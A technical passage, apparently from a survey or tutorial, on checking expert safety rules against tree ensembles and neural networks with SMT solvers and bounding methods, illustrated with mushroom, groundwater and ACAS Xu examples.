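In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of such cases and consider counterexamples far from the data weak evidence. They study sensitivity, meaning whether changing certain attributes can change the class. One of their examples is a tree ensemble that reads handwritten digits. A solver can find two images that differ only in the pixels allowed to change, one labelled 3 by the model and the other 8, but both are shapeless blobs. A second pair is more worrying because both images look like a 3, yet changing 20 pixels makes the model confidently answer 8.

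To find more realistic counterexamples, they use two methods, which one could also apply to safety rules. One is to give each input a likelihood and ask the solver for the counterexample with the highest. The thresholds in the trees divide each attribute's range into intervals. For attribute j, let πⱼ(xⱼ) be the share of the recorded cases that fall in the same interval as xⱼ. The likelihood of the whole input is the product

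π(x) = π₁(x₁) · π₂(x₂) · ... · πₙ(xₙ)

For a pair of inputs, Varshney and colleagues multiply the two likelihoods. This treats the attributes as independent, and they acknowledge that it works less well when the attributes are not. In the diabetes counterexample, suppose 5% of the patients fall in the interval that contains 8 pregnancies and 10% in the one that contains age 21. The product is 0.5%, or about 4 of the 768 patients, although the true number in both intervals is probably zero.

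The other method handles such combinations better. It looks for cavities, which are boxes in the input space that contain no recorded case, and excludes them from the search. If no recorded patient under 25 has had more than 7 pregnancies, the method adds the condition "age ≥ 25 or pregnancies ≤ 7", and the solver searches only inputs that satisfy it.

Searching for the likeliest counterexample doesn't affect the verdict on a safety rule. If V contains anything, the solver can still return something, and it returns the member of V that an expert will find easiest to take seriously. Excluding cavities or setting a minimum likelihood does change the verdict. Expert rules matter most where records are scarce, so a search that skips every empty box may skip most of the premise. If a developer allowed boxes that limit all the attributes at once, only regions containing recorded cases would remain,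 and the check would do little more than run the model on its own data.

The main objection to excluding unfamiliar inputs is that safety rules exist to cover them. An input can be rare in the records but common where people use the model, as when a mushroom app trained on one continent's species becomes popular on another. Kumar calls data-aware search a middle ground, and the approach has some merit because a developer who insists on an empty V may give up accuracy to correct the model's answer for a kind of patient the clinic will never see. This affects how urgent the repair is, but the model still violates the rule.

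### Narrow margins, ties and abstentions

One of the models that Kumar tested was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up learned curves for single attributes and for pairs of attributes. It broke the groundwater rule at a depth of 5.003 metres, with a score of only +0.012, or a predicted probability of 50.3%. This still counts as a violation because the rule is about the predicted class, which is what the engineer receives.

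Some definitions leave out cases where the model's probability is close to 50%. Varshney and colleagues use a gap g and count a pair of inputs as a violation only if one has a probability of at least 0.5 + g and the other at most 0.5 − g. Zhao and colleagues consider only inputs for which the model's confidence (the probability of the class it chooses) exceeds a threshold κ. They argue that real applications often exclude low-confidence outputs from decisions. With κ = 0.6, the site at 50.3% would not count.

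Whether a safety check can leave out low-confidence answers depends on what the application does with them. If it withholds every answer below 60% confidence, a check with κ = 0.6 describes the system correctly. If it displays "edible" at 55%, someone may eat the mushroom, so the check should include that answer. A developer willing to tolerate narrow failures should write the tolerance into the rule, as a bound on the score, before running the check. Choosing the bound after seeing the counterexamples makes it too easy to pick one the model happens to meet.

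A tie, meaning a score of exactly zero, counts as a violation if the software resolves it in favour of the wrong class. Kumar assigns ties to the class without a hazard, which violates the mushroom rule but satisfies his own rules against false alarms. Zhao and colleagues define the output at a probability of exactly one half as 0. Since 0 is neither of their two classes (1 and −1), a tie also violates the mushroom rule by the definition of V. In practice, the software has to choose a class. The Python library scikit-learn, for example, resolves a tie in a random forest by taking the class that comes first in sorted order, so it returns "edible" rather than "poisonous". Ties can easily occur in random forests, for example when 100 trees split 50 to 50.

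A model that abstains by answering "uncertain" also violates the mushroom rule, but it satisfies the weaker rule "never label it edible". The weaker rule may be safe if a mycologist examines the specimen whenever the model abstains. But a model that always abstains would satisfy it, so the developer should also limit how often the model may abstain. If the app instead responds to an abstention with a blank screen, which users are likely to take as an all-clear, the original rule is better.

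### The model that counts is the one people use

Suppose 99 trees in a random forest label an odourless mushroom with a green print poisonous and one labels it edible. The forest satisfies the rule if its answer is "poisonous" for this and every other input in the premise, because f in the definition of V is the whole forest. The checking method in Silas still reports a failure here because it examines each tree separately to save time. Bride and colleagues acknowledge that a tree may break the specification while the others outvote it.

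Rounding causes a similar problem, because the solver analyses a formula and users run a program. Suppose three trees output −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3 for a mushroom that satisfies the rule's premise. A computer cannot store any of these numbers exactly in 32 bits, and the exact sum of the stored values is about +0.000000007. A solver that uses exact arithmetic therefore gets a score above zero, which means poisonous. A program that adds the numbers in this order and rounds to 32 bits after each step gets exactly 0 and labels the mushroom edible. This is a violation, since f is the program that people use, but the solver misses it.

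The opposite error, where the solver returns a counterexample that exists only in exact arithmetic, is easier to catch because running the real model on the counterexample exposes the false alarm. Kumar confirmed all of his counterexamples this way. This check isn't possible when the solver reports that no counterexample exists, because there is no input to run.

A small safety margin closes this gap. The developer can ask whether any input in the premise has a score of at most 0.0001, instead of at most 0. With 100 trees and running totals below 4, each addition contributes a rounding error of at most 2⁻²³, so the errors add up to about 0.00001 at most. If the solver finds no such input, the rounded scores must all be above zero too. The margin can cause an occasional false alarm, when a score falls between 0 and 0.0001.

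### How severe is a violation?

Two models can violate the same rule and receive the same verdict even though one is far more dangerous than the other. A developer deciding what to repair first therefore also needs a measure of severity, and there are at least three.

**The margin of the score** is how far the score lies on the wrong side of the limit. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* is one of several works that consider the ensemble's confidence when checking sensitivity. Kumar's counterexamples have margins from +0.012 to +2.31, which correspond to probabilities from 50.3% to 91%. A large margin means the model gives the wrong class a high probability, so the displayed probability does not warn the user, and slightly adjusting the threshold between the classes will not fix the violation.

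A solver stops at any input that makes the formula true, so the margin of the first counterexample can be far below the largest one. For the groundwater rule and an ordinary XGBoost model, Kumar reports a counterexample with a score of +0.065 and, elsewhere, another with +2.31. When he repeated the check with a depth limit of 3 metres, the solver returned a counterexample with a score of +0.131, even though the site with +2.31 has groundwater 5.65 metres deep and so breaks the 3-metre rule too. To find the worst case, the developer can repeat the query with a higher and higher minimum score until the solver finds nothing.

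**The share of the premise region.** This is the size of V divided by the size of the whole region where the premise holds. In the same XGBoost model, the violations of the distance rule occupy a sliver between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the open face, on slopes below 0.05%. The premise covers distances from 2.5 to 3.29 km and slopes up to 10.5%, so the sliver's share of it is at most

(0.005 / 0.79) × (0.05 / 10.5) ≈ 0.00003,

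or 0.003%. The same model would apparently have passed if Kumar had set the limit at 2.51 km.

For a model with many trees, the share is too hard to work out by hand, but programs can estimate it. A tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes. BoxQTE, a tool by Zhao and colleagues, finds the combinations of boxes that contain fairness violations and gives lower and upper bounds on the share, which the user can read at any time while it runs. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into discrete regions and counts those that are susceptible to sensitivity, with a certified error bound and a stated confidence level. Both tools address fairness or sensitivity, so they would need adapting to expert rules.

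This measure's weakness is that it depends on the limits of X. If Kumar had allowed slopes up to 21%, the sliver's share would have halved, but the model would be no safer. For the mushrooms, the share is taken over trillions of combinations, so a combination that no real mushroom has counts as much as a common one.

**The probability of occurrence** is the chance that a real input falls in V, and it is usually what a risk manager wants to know. It can be calculated over all inputs or only over those that meet the premise, and the two figures can differ widely. A model that mislabels 36 of the 72 green-print records is wrong on 50% of the records that the rule covers but on only 0.44% of all 8,124 records. The first figure measures how badly the model has failed to learn the rule, and the second measures how often users will encounter the failure. If people photograph a million mushrooms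 a year with the same mix of species, the model will give about 4,400 dangerous answers a year.

Estimating this probability requires a distribution, which nobody knows well for rare inputs. The product of shares that Varshney and colleagues use is a crude substitute. None of the three measures includes the harm done by each error. Errors on one deadly species may matter more than errors across a large region of mushrooms that cause an upset stomach.

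### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A check can end in three ways. "Violated" means it found an input in V, and "satisfied" means it proved that V is empty. "Undecided" means it did neither, usually because it ran out of time or used too rough an approximation.

An experiment by Devos and colleagues produced all three outcomes. Their model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They searched for two people who differ only in sex, where the model gives one a probability of at least p of earning less than $50,000 and the other a probability of at most 1 − p. For values of p up to 0.8, the solver found such pairs fairly easily, and above 0.85 it proved that none exist. Between 0.8 and 0.85, it did not finish within 20 minutes. These unfinished searches lay near the point where the answer changes, so a rule that a model only just satisfies or violates may be especially likely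 to remain undecided.

An undecided check can still be useful. Devos and colleagues split the input domain into parts and check each one separately. The rule is violated if any part contains a counterexample, and satisfied only if the solver proves that none does. If the solver proves the mushroom rule for specimens from woods but runs out of time on those from grassland, the developer knows where to use more computing time or collect more specimens.

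The developer should not treat "no counterexample found" as a pass. Wang and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated rules on a random forest trained on physics data, and their tool found counterexamples to 58 of them. The other 42 are undecided, because the forest may well violate some of them on inputs the tool did not check.

### The vacuous pass

A rule is also satisfied when no permitted input meets its premise, because V is then empty whatever the model predicts. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true, and a solver reports it in the same way as a proof that depends on the model's predictions. The earlier mistakes of coding a spore print as grey instead of green and confusing metres with kilometres both lead to vacuous passes. Background constraints that contradict each other also cause vacuous passes, because they leave X empty and the model then passes every rule.

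To avoid this, the developer can ask the solver before the main check whether X contains any input that meets the premise. This query does not include the trees, so it is usually quick. The developer should also look at the input the solver returns, because a strange example may reveal a mistake in the premise.

You can also test the set-up by running the check on a fake model that labels everything edible. For this model, V is the entire premise region, so the check must report a violation. If it reports a pass, either the premise is empty or the conclusion contains a mistake, such as swapped class codes. A fake model that labels everything poisonous must pass.

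A non-vacuous pass may still cover very little, as with the narrow strip of shaking in Kumar's distance rule. Developers who report that a model satisfies a rule should therefore state the input domain and, if possible, how many recorded cases meet the rule's premise.

### Two opposite meanings of "sound"

Authors often describe a checking method as "sound but incomplete", and the phrase can mean two nearly opposite things.

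Bride and colleagues call a method "sound" if every pass it reports is true. Silas is sound when there are two classes. If the ensemble labels an input positive, at least one tree did too, and if that tree satisfies the specification, the input meets the condition for positive predictions. The same holds for negative predictions. So if all the trees satisfy the specification, the ensemble does too. The method is incomplete because a tree that violates the specification can cause a false alarm even when the other trees outvote it.

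With three classes, a pass from Silas would no longer be reliable, as Bride and colleagues note. Suppose the rule is never to label a green-spored mushroom edible, and a forest has two trees:

| | Edible | Poisonous | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Tree 2 | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Average | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Neither tree chooses "edible", so both obey the rule, but the forest does choose it.

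Wang and colleagues call their method "sound but incomplete." Every violation it reports is real, because it runs the original model on each candidate, but finding no violations does not prove that there are none. A developer who reads both papers and assumes that they use these words in the same way could mistake a run that finds no violations for the guarantee that Silas gives.

| Method | If it reports a pass | If it reports a violation |
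|---|---|---|
| Silas, with two classes (Bride and colleagues) | The pass is true | It may be a false alarm |
| Search for counterexamples (Wang and colleagues) | It never proves a pass | The violation is true |
| SMT solver on the whole ensemble, if it finishes (Kumar) | The pass is true, apart from rounding | The violation is true once the real model confirms it |

Researchers use "sound" in two ways. A sound method never proves anything false, but some researchers set out to prove that a model is safe and others that it is faulty. For a safety rule, a false pass is the more dangerous mistake, so here a check is sound if every "rule satisfied" verdict it gives is true. It is complete if it confirms every rule the model satisfies, without false alarms or undecided cases.

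## How is a rule checked against an ensemble of decision trees?

To see how a developer translates a tree ensemble into a formula, take a mushroom classifier with three trees, each with a single question:

| Tree | Question | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour tree | No odour? | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Spore tree | Green spore print? | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gill tree | Narrow gills? | +0.2 | −0.1 |

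Gills in the mushroom data are either narrow or broad. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and as before, a score above zero means "poisonous".

### From trees to a formula

One way to translate a tree comes from Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*. They turn each path from the root to a leaf into an implication. The "if" part joins the answers along the path, and the "then" part gives the tree's output. The spore tree has two paths, so with y₂ for its output, the formula is:

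(spore print = green → y₂ = 0.7) ∧ (spore print ≠ green → y₂ = −0.2)

Devos and colleagues use an equivalent form with "or", in which each part states both the condition and the output:

(spore print = green ∧ y₂ = 0.7) ∨ (spore print ≠ green ∧ y₂ = −0.2)

The implications for a tree's paths must be joined with "and". Bride and colleagues print a formula that joins them with "or", which must be another misprint. A mushroom follows only one path through a tree, so the implications for all the other paths are automatically true. If "or" joined them, the whole formula would be true for any output, and a solver would report violations that the tree doesn't produce.

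Kumar writes each tree as a nested if-then-else expression, which is closer to program code. In a deeper tree, another if-then-else takes the place of a leaf value. For example, a tree that first tests the shaking p and then either the slope s or the shaking again becomes:

If(p < 0.42, If(s < 0.05, w₁, w₂), If(p < 0.48, w₃, w₄))

Here w₁ to w₄ are the leaf values. The ensemble is the sum of these expressions. Kumar's main XGBoost model, with 100 trees of depth 5, becomes a single expression with 2,380 leaves.

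The developer then joins three things with "and": the model, the negated rule and the input domain. Here is the full check of the mushroom rule in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, where `ite` means "if-then-else":

```
(declare-const odour_none Bool)
(declare-const print_green Bool)
(declare-const gills_narrow Bool)
(define-fun t1 () Real (ite odour_none (- 0.4) 0.6))
(define-fun t2 () Real (ite print_green 0.7 (- 0.2)))
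(define-fun t3 () Real (ite gills_narrow 0.2 (- 0.1)))
(assert odour_none)               ; the premise
(assert print_green)
(assert (<= (+ t1 t2 t3) 0))      ; the broken conclusion
(check-sat)
```

The input domain needs no extra lines here, because every combination of the three answers is possible. The premise fixes the outputs of the odour tree and the spore tree, so only the gills can vary:

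- narrow gills: −0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.5
- broad gills: −0.4 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2

Both scores are above zero, so the solver returns `unsat` and the rule holds. If the gill tree's output for broad gills were −0.4 instead of −0.1, the score for broad gills would be −0.4 + 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.1. The solver would then return `sat` and a counterexample, which would be an odourless mushroom with a green spore print and broad gills. The other 19 attributes could have any value, because no tree tests them.

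Hundreds of trees produce too many cases to list, so the solver assumes an answer to one question and works out what follows. For instance, assuming that groundwater is deeper than 5 metres also answers every question about whether it is deeper than 2.5 metres. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the solver records the assumptions responsible and never tries that combination again. One such record can rule out a huge number of inputs. For formulas that contain only sums and comparisons with constants, this process always ends, but it may take too long to be practical.

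The translation has to include everything that contributes to the score. XGBoost adds a constant called the base score to every sum, and Kumar warns that it stores this constant separately from the trees. If the three-tree classifier had a base score of −0.3, its scores under the premise would be 0.2 and −0.1, and it would break the rule. A developer who left the constant out would still see the check pass. A pass gives no counterexample to run through the model, so it helps to compare the formula's scores with the model's on some ordinary inputs first. Kumar did this with 20 test cases for his explainable boosting machine, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹².

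Each curve in that model is a series of flat steps, so it becomes a chain of if-then-else expressions. The curves for single attributes needed about 2,900 such expressions, and the six terms for pairs of attributes needed about 23,400. Kumar's check of the distance rule on this larger formula took 22 minutes.

### Checking each tree alone

A single tree can be checked by looking at each leaf once. The tree breaks a rule exactly when some leaf has an output the rule forbids and the box of inputs that reach that leaf overlaps the rule's premise. Silas therefore gives the solver one tree at a time, and the ensemble passes if every tree does.

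This shortcut raises a false alarm on the three mushroom trees. Together they obey the rule, but only the spore tree obeys it by itself. The odour tree labels every odourless mushroom edible, including those with green prints, and the gill tree labels every mushroom with broad gills edible. If the gill tree's −0.1 changes to −0.4, the ensemble breaks the rule, but the same two trees fail as before. The shortcut therefore gives the same result for a safe ensemble and an unsafe one, because it considers only which class each tree chooses, not how strongly it favours that class.

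False alarms are likely in an ordinary random forest. A tree that never tests spore colour can pass only if it labels all odourless mushrooms poisonous, and most odourless mushrooms in the data are edible. Since only some of the attributes are available for each question in a tree, many trees may have branches that don't test spore colour. Silas also offers training that builds the rule into every tree, and the shortcut works better for models trained that way.

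When every tree passes, the guarantee for two classes holds because a sum of positive numbers is positive. Bride and colleagues say their techniques also apply to boosted models, but these can add a base score to the trees' outputs, so the developer must check that score too, as if it were another tree. For example, if three trees each output +0.1 for a green-spored mushroom and the base score is −0.5, all three trees pass but the ensemble's score is −0.2.

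The guarantee can fail with three classes, as in the earlier forest that labelled a mushroom edible although neither of its trees did. It can fail even when every tree gives every class a nonzero probability. Suppose that for one input, two trees give the three classes the probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.50). The average is (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), so the forest outputs the second class although neither tree does. This cannot happen with two classes, because a class that loses in every tree has a probability below half in each, and therefore below half on average.

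If every tree chooses "poisonous" for an input, then "poisonous" beats each other class in every tree, and so also on average. The warning by Bride and colleagues about three or more classes is therefore too pessimistic for the mushroom rule. The failure they warn about affects only rules that allow more than one answer, such as "never label this mushroom edible".

Monotonicity rules allow a similar shortcut. If no tree's output falls as the shaking increases, the sum doesn't fall either. Kumar used this to prove his shaking rule for a model of 100 trees. The 100 separate checks took 0.6 seconds in total, while the direct check, with two copies of the whole ensemble, took 480 seconds. Every tree passed, as expected, because he had trained this model with a constraint that makes every tree monotonic. In an ordinary model, one tree's output may fall while another's rises by more, and then only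 the direct check can show whether the rule holds.

### Adding up the lowest outputs

A better quick check uses the size of each tree's output. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani add up the lowest leaf values of all the trees, and separately the highest, to get lower and upper bounds on the ensemble's score. For a safety rule, the sums should include only the leaves that an input satisfying the rule's premise can reach. Devos and colleagues call this pruning. For example, in a question about men aged 32 or older, they drop every branch that requires an age below 23.

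Under the mushroom premise, the lowest outputs the three trees can give are −0.4, +0.7 and −0.1. These add up to 0.2, so the score is always above zero and the rule holds. This check looks at each leaf only once and avoids the false alarm that Silas would raise.

The quick check can itself raise false alarms when the trees' lowest outputs cannot occur together. For example, the changed gill tree outputs −0.4 for broad gills, and a fourth tree might output −0.3 for narrow gills and +0.5 for broad ones. The lowest outputs of the four trees then add up to −0.4 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.4, but no mushroom can get this score because its gills would have to be both broad and narrow. The possible scores are 0.2 for narrow gills and 0.4 for broad ones, so the ensemble obeys the rule even though the quick check cannot prove it.

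VoTE, the tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, tries the quick check first when it tests whether all predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, this was enough for every random forest and took a fraction of a second. For the boosted models, the limits from the quick check were too loose, and VoTE had to switch to an exact method. With 25 boosted trees of depth 15, that took almost two and a half hours.

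### Going through every region

An exact method has to determine which combinations of leaves a single input can reach. VoTE and its predecessor VoRF do this by splitting the input domain along the questions of one tree, splitting each piece along the questions of the next, and discarding any empty pieces. Each piece left after the last tree is a box in which the score is constant, so one comparison shows whether the whole box obeys the rule. If a box fails, VoTE stops and returns it as a counterexample.

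An ensemble of B trees of depth d has up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves. With 25 trees of depth 20, that is 2⁵⁰⁰, far more than any computer could examine. The method depends on most of these being contradictory, such as a leaf that requires x ≤ 0 combined with one that requires x > 5. VoTE explores the smaller part of each split first to reach contradictions sooner. On random forests that predict vehicle collisions, this was up to 2.5 times as fast as VoRF's fixed order.

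*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) presents the same problem as a graph. Every leaf is a point, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common region, so a group of leaves, one from each tree, can occur together exactly when lines connect every pair. The algorithm finds the possible combinations for two trees, merges each into a single box, and adds the remaining trees one by one. This is practical when there are few trees or few attributes.

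Kumar's XGBoost model shows how much it helps to have few attributes. Its 100 trees have 2,380 leaves in total, so there are up to about 10¹³⁷ ways to pick one leaf from each tree. But the trees contain only 2,280 questions, all about the same four attributes. Even if every question has a different threshold, they cut the input space into at most 571⁴ cells, or about 10¹¹, so nearly all combinations of leaves are contradictory.

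Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and different trees tend to test different pixels, so their leaves rarely contradict each other. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani listed all regions for ensembles of up to four trees of depth 10, but gave up on five trees after 72 hours.

VoTE goes through the regions and adds up the trees' outputs with the same 32-bit numbers, and in the same order, as the software it checks. It therefore reproduces the software's rounding errors, which an SMT solver misses when it uses exact arithmetic.

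### Searching for the lowest score

Devos and colleagues later built Veritas, a dedicated search tool described in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). It can search for the lowest score among inputs that satisfy the premise, instead of checking whether any of them has a score of zero or less.

The search starts with a quick estimate of the lowest score and refines it. In the four-tree ensemble, the trees' lowest outputs add up to a first estimate of −0.4. Splitting the mushrooms by gill width raises the estimate to 0.2 for narrow gills and 0.4 for broad ones, so no mushroom that satisfies the premise can score below 0.2. In a larger ensemble, Veritas repeatedly splits the region with the lowest estimate. Each estimate adds the lowest outputs still possible in the remaining trees, so it can be too low but never too high. The search therefore cannot overlook a region that contains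 the true minimum.

At any moment, Veritas can report a lower bound on the true minimum, taken from the estimates, and an upper bound. The model satisfies the rule if the lower bound is above zero and violates it if the upper bound is zero or less. Either can happen long before the search finds the exact minimum. If time runs out while the bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, the check is undecided, but the lower bound still limits how large the margin of a violation could be. The paper reports tighter bounds and shorter running times than earlier tools.

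### Why some ensembles defeat every method

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that deciding whether a tree ensemble scores any input above zero is NP-complete. The same holds for scores below zero. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. A fast method for one such problem would lead to fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

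The proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known problem in the family. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false meets them all. Each condition can be turned into a tree with three levels of questions, which outputs −1 in the one case that fails the condition (a false, b true, c false) and 0 otherwise. If the score is the sum of the trees plus 0.5, it is above zero only if no tree outputs −1, which means that every condition holds. A method that could quickly check any ensemble could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

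Running the model on a counterexample quickly confirms a violation, but a full proof of a pass may be extremely long.

The theorem concerns the worst-case ensembles, and the paper notes that the ones learning programs produce may be easier to check. Some restricted kinds of ensemble are always easy to check. If every tree has only one question, as in the mushroom example, one can first combine the trees that test the same attribute. The gill tree and the fourth tree together give −0.1 for narrow gills and +0.1 for broad ones. If a rule limits each attribute separately, the lowest possible score is the sum of the lowest allowed values for each attribute, here −0.4 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2. However, such a model cannot represent two attributes that matter only in combination.

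Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, propose a different restriction. They study robustness, which is whether a model's answer stays correct when an input changes slightly. In one of their examples, three trees vote, with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17 for the same attribute. All three correctly classify an input with the value 11, which an attacker can change by at most 2. Lowering the value can fool the tree with threshold 10, and raising it can fool the tree with threshold 12, but no change fools both. The majority vote is therefore always correct, even though two of the trees are vulnerable individually.

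These conflicts make the problem hard. Calzavara and colleagues remove them by training "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds for the same attribute in different trees differ by more than twice the largest allowed change. An attacker then has to change different attributes to fool different trees, so one can check each tree separately and combine the results. The time to check an input grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble, and checking took seconds in their experiments. They report some loss of accuracy, which they consider acceptable.

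This does not carry over to domain safety rules, because an attribute that the premise leaves free can take any value in the input domain and cross every threshold. The same benefit would require that no two trees test the same free attribute. The sum of the trees' lowest outputs would then be exact, provided that the input domain also limits each attribute separately. But the mushroom rule leaves 20 attributes free, so at most 20 trees could test free attributes.

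### How large an ensemble can one check?

The published running times come from different computers, data and questions, so they don't show which tool is fastest.

| Question | Ensemble | Attributes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can small disturbances change the class of any of 3,000 test cases? (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, VoTE) | Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 6 | 42 minutes |
| The same, after training on noisy data | Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 6 | 15 hours |
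| Is every predicted house price below 10 million? (Sato and colleagues, Z3) | XGBoost, 100 trees, depth 3 | 7 | 1 second |
| The same | XGBoost, 200 trees, depth 3 | 7 | 11 minutes |
| The same | XGBoost, 320 trees, depth 3 | 7 | 20 hours |
| The same | XGBoost, 100 trees, depth 14 | 7 | 15 hours |
| Does the model predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m? (Kumar, Z3) | XGBoost, 100 trees, depth 5 | 4 | Under 1 second |
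| Does each tree obey the recalled-car rule? (Bride and colleagues, Silas) | Random forest, 1,000 trees, depth up to 32 | 32 | Under 20 minutes |

Silas handles by far the largest ensemble because it solves an easier problem. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, and it can run on several processors in parallel. Bride and colleagues also note that many of their trees stopped growing before reaching a depth of 32.

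The VoTE figures come from checks of small boxes around the test cases, where each input could vary by only 0.05 in either direction. A rule such as the mushroom rule covers a much larger region, so checking it could take far longer with the same forest. The number of trees and their maximum depth are also a poor guide to how long a check will take. The two forests in the table are the same on both measures, but the noisy data produced trees with fewer short branches, and the check took 21 times as long.

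In the whole-ensemble check by Sato and colleagues, increasing the number of trees from 100 to 200 multiplied the time by almost 700. Each additional level of depth multiplied the time by 1.7 to 4.4. With 330 trees, or with 100 trees of depth 15, the check exceeded their 24-hour limit.

Sato and colleagues describe their method as practical for fewer than about 200 trees and a depth below 5. These limits are lower than the table suggests because they wanted to find every region that contains violations, so that a filter could block those inputs. For one rule and a model of 100 trees, this took 822 calls to the solver. A developer who only wants to know whether a model satisfies a rule needs one call and can often check a larger model.

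Proving a rule can also take longer than finding a violation, because the solver can stop at the first counterexample but needs to rule out a violation for every input to complete a proof. All of Kumar's checks of a whole XGBoost ensemble that finished within a second found a counterexample. The only rule that Kumar proved for a whole XGBoost ensemble in a single query was the shaking rule, which took eight minutes, partly because its formula contains two copies of the model. A developer who found violations in seconds should therefore allow much more time to check the repaired model.

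Newer tools combine SMT solvers with integer programming, which optimises a sum when some variables must be whole numbers. Kumar reports that the 2026 data-aware method of Varshney and colleagues works this way and scales to ensembles of 800 trees. They built it to check sensitivity, so that figure may not hold for expert rules.

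## How is a rule checked against a neural network or a model that cannot be inspected?

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is an if-then-else, like a question in a decision tree, so it translates exactly into a formula. Unlike a tree's leaf, which stores a constant, a ReLU that receives a positive sum outputs that sum, which varies with the network's input.

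Here is a small network for the mushroom rule:

score = 2·relu(a + b − 1) + 3·relu(c) − 4·relu(c − 0.2)

The input a is 1 if the mushroom has no odour and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the spore print is green. The input c is a measurement rescaled to run from 0 to 1, such as cap width. The first neuron is active only when a and b are both 1, which is the rule's premise. In SMT-LIB, the search for a violation looks like this:

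```
(define-fun relu ((x Real)) Real (ite (>= x 0) x 0))
(declare-const a Real)
(declare-const b Real)
(declare-const c Real)
(define-fun score () Real
  (- (+ (* 2 (relu (- (+ a b) 1))) (* 3 (relu c)))
     (* 4 (relu (- c 0.2)))))
(assert (and (= a 1) (= b 1) (>= c 0) (<= c 1)))
(assert (<= score 0))
(check-sat)
```

Under the premise, the first neuron contributes 2. When c is at most 0.2, the last neuron is zero and the score is 2 + 3c, which is never below 2. When c is above 0.2, the score is 2 + 3c − 4(c − 0.2) = 2.8 − c, which falls to 1.8 at c = 1. The lowest score is 1.8, so the solver returns `unsat` and the network satisfies the rule.

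That argument needed two cases because one neuron could be either active or inactive. With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. Most verifiers therefore delay splitting into cases for as long as possible.

### Bounding the score and splitting the inputs

The simplest way to avoid cases is interval bound propagation, which works out a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, layer by layer. With c between 0 and 1, relu(c) lies between 0 and 1, and relu(c − 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.8. The lower bound on the score combines the lowest value of the term that is added with the highest value of the term that is subtracted:

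2 + 3·0 − 4·0.8 = −1.2

The bound of −1.2 is below the true minimum of 1.8 because the calculation uses c = 0 in one neuron and c = 1 in another. Adding up the lowest leaf values of several trees can give too low a bound for the same reason. A bound of −1.2 neither proves the rule nor supplies a mushroom that breaks it, so the check is undecided.

Splitting the range of c at 0.5 and bounding each half separately settles the matter:

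| Part | relu(c) | relu(c − 0.2) | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 2 + 0 − 1.2 = 0.8 |
| c from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 2 + 1.5 − 3.2 = 0.3 |

Both bounds are above zero, so the rule holds for every c. In this procedure, called branch and bound, a verifier keeps splitting the undecided parts until every part has a positive bound or until it finds an input that breaks the rule.

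Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, instead of storing just two numbers for it. Between c = 0 and c = 1, relu(c − 0.2) never rises above the straight line 0.8c, and relu(c) is c. The score is therefore at least 2 + 3c − 4·0.8c = 2 − 0.2c, which is never below 1.8. This is the exact minimum, found without a split. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, so splitting is still necessary.

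A verifier can also split on a neuron, assuming first that it is active and then that it is inactive. This is usually better for networks with many inputs, because halving each of 100 inputs once would produce about 10³⁰ parts. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function whose minimum is easy to find. So in principle, branch and bound always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, though it may take far too long.

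Many tools look for a violation before they attempt a proof. Suppose the last weight in the example were −7 instead of −4. The score at c = 1 would be 2 + 3 − 5.6 = −0.6, and the network would break the rule for every c of 0.85 or more. A common search method, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the permitted region and moves in steps that lower the score. From c = 0.5 it moves up to c = 1 and finds the violation. From c = 0.1 it moves down to c = 0, where the score is 2, and gets stuck. Trying many starting points helps, but a failed search does not prove that the network follows the rule.

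### The collision-avoidance rules

The classic hand-written rules for neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that turned sensor readings into advice. For a prototype, they trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and these need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

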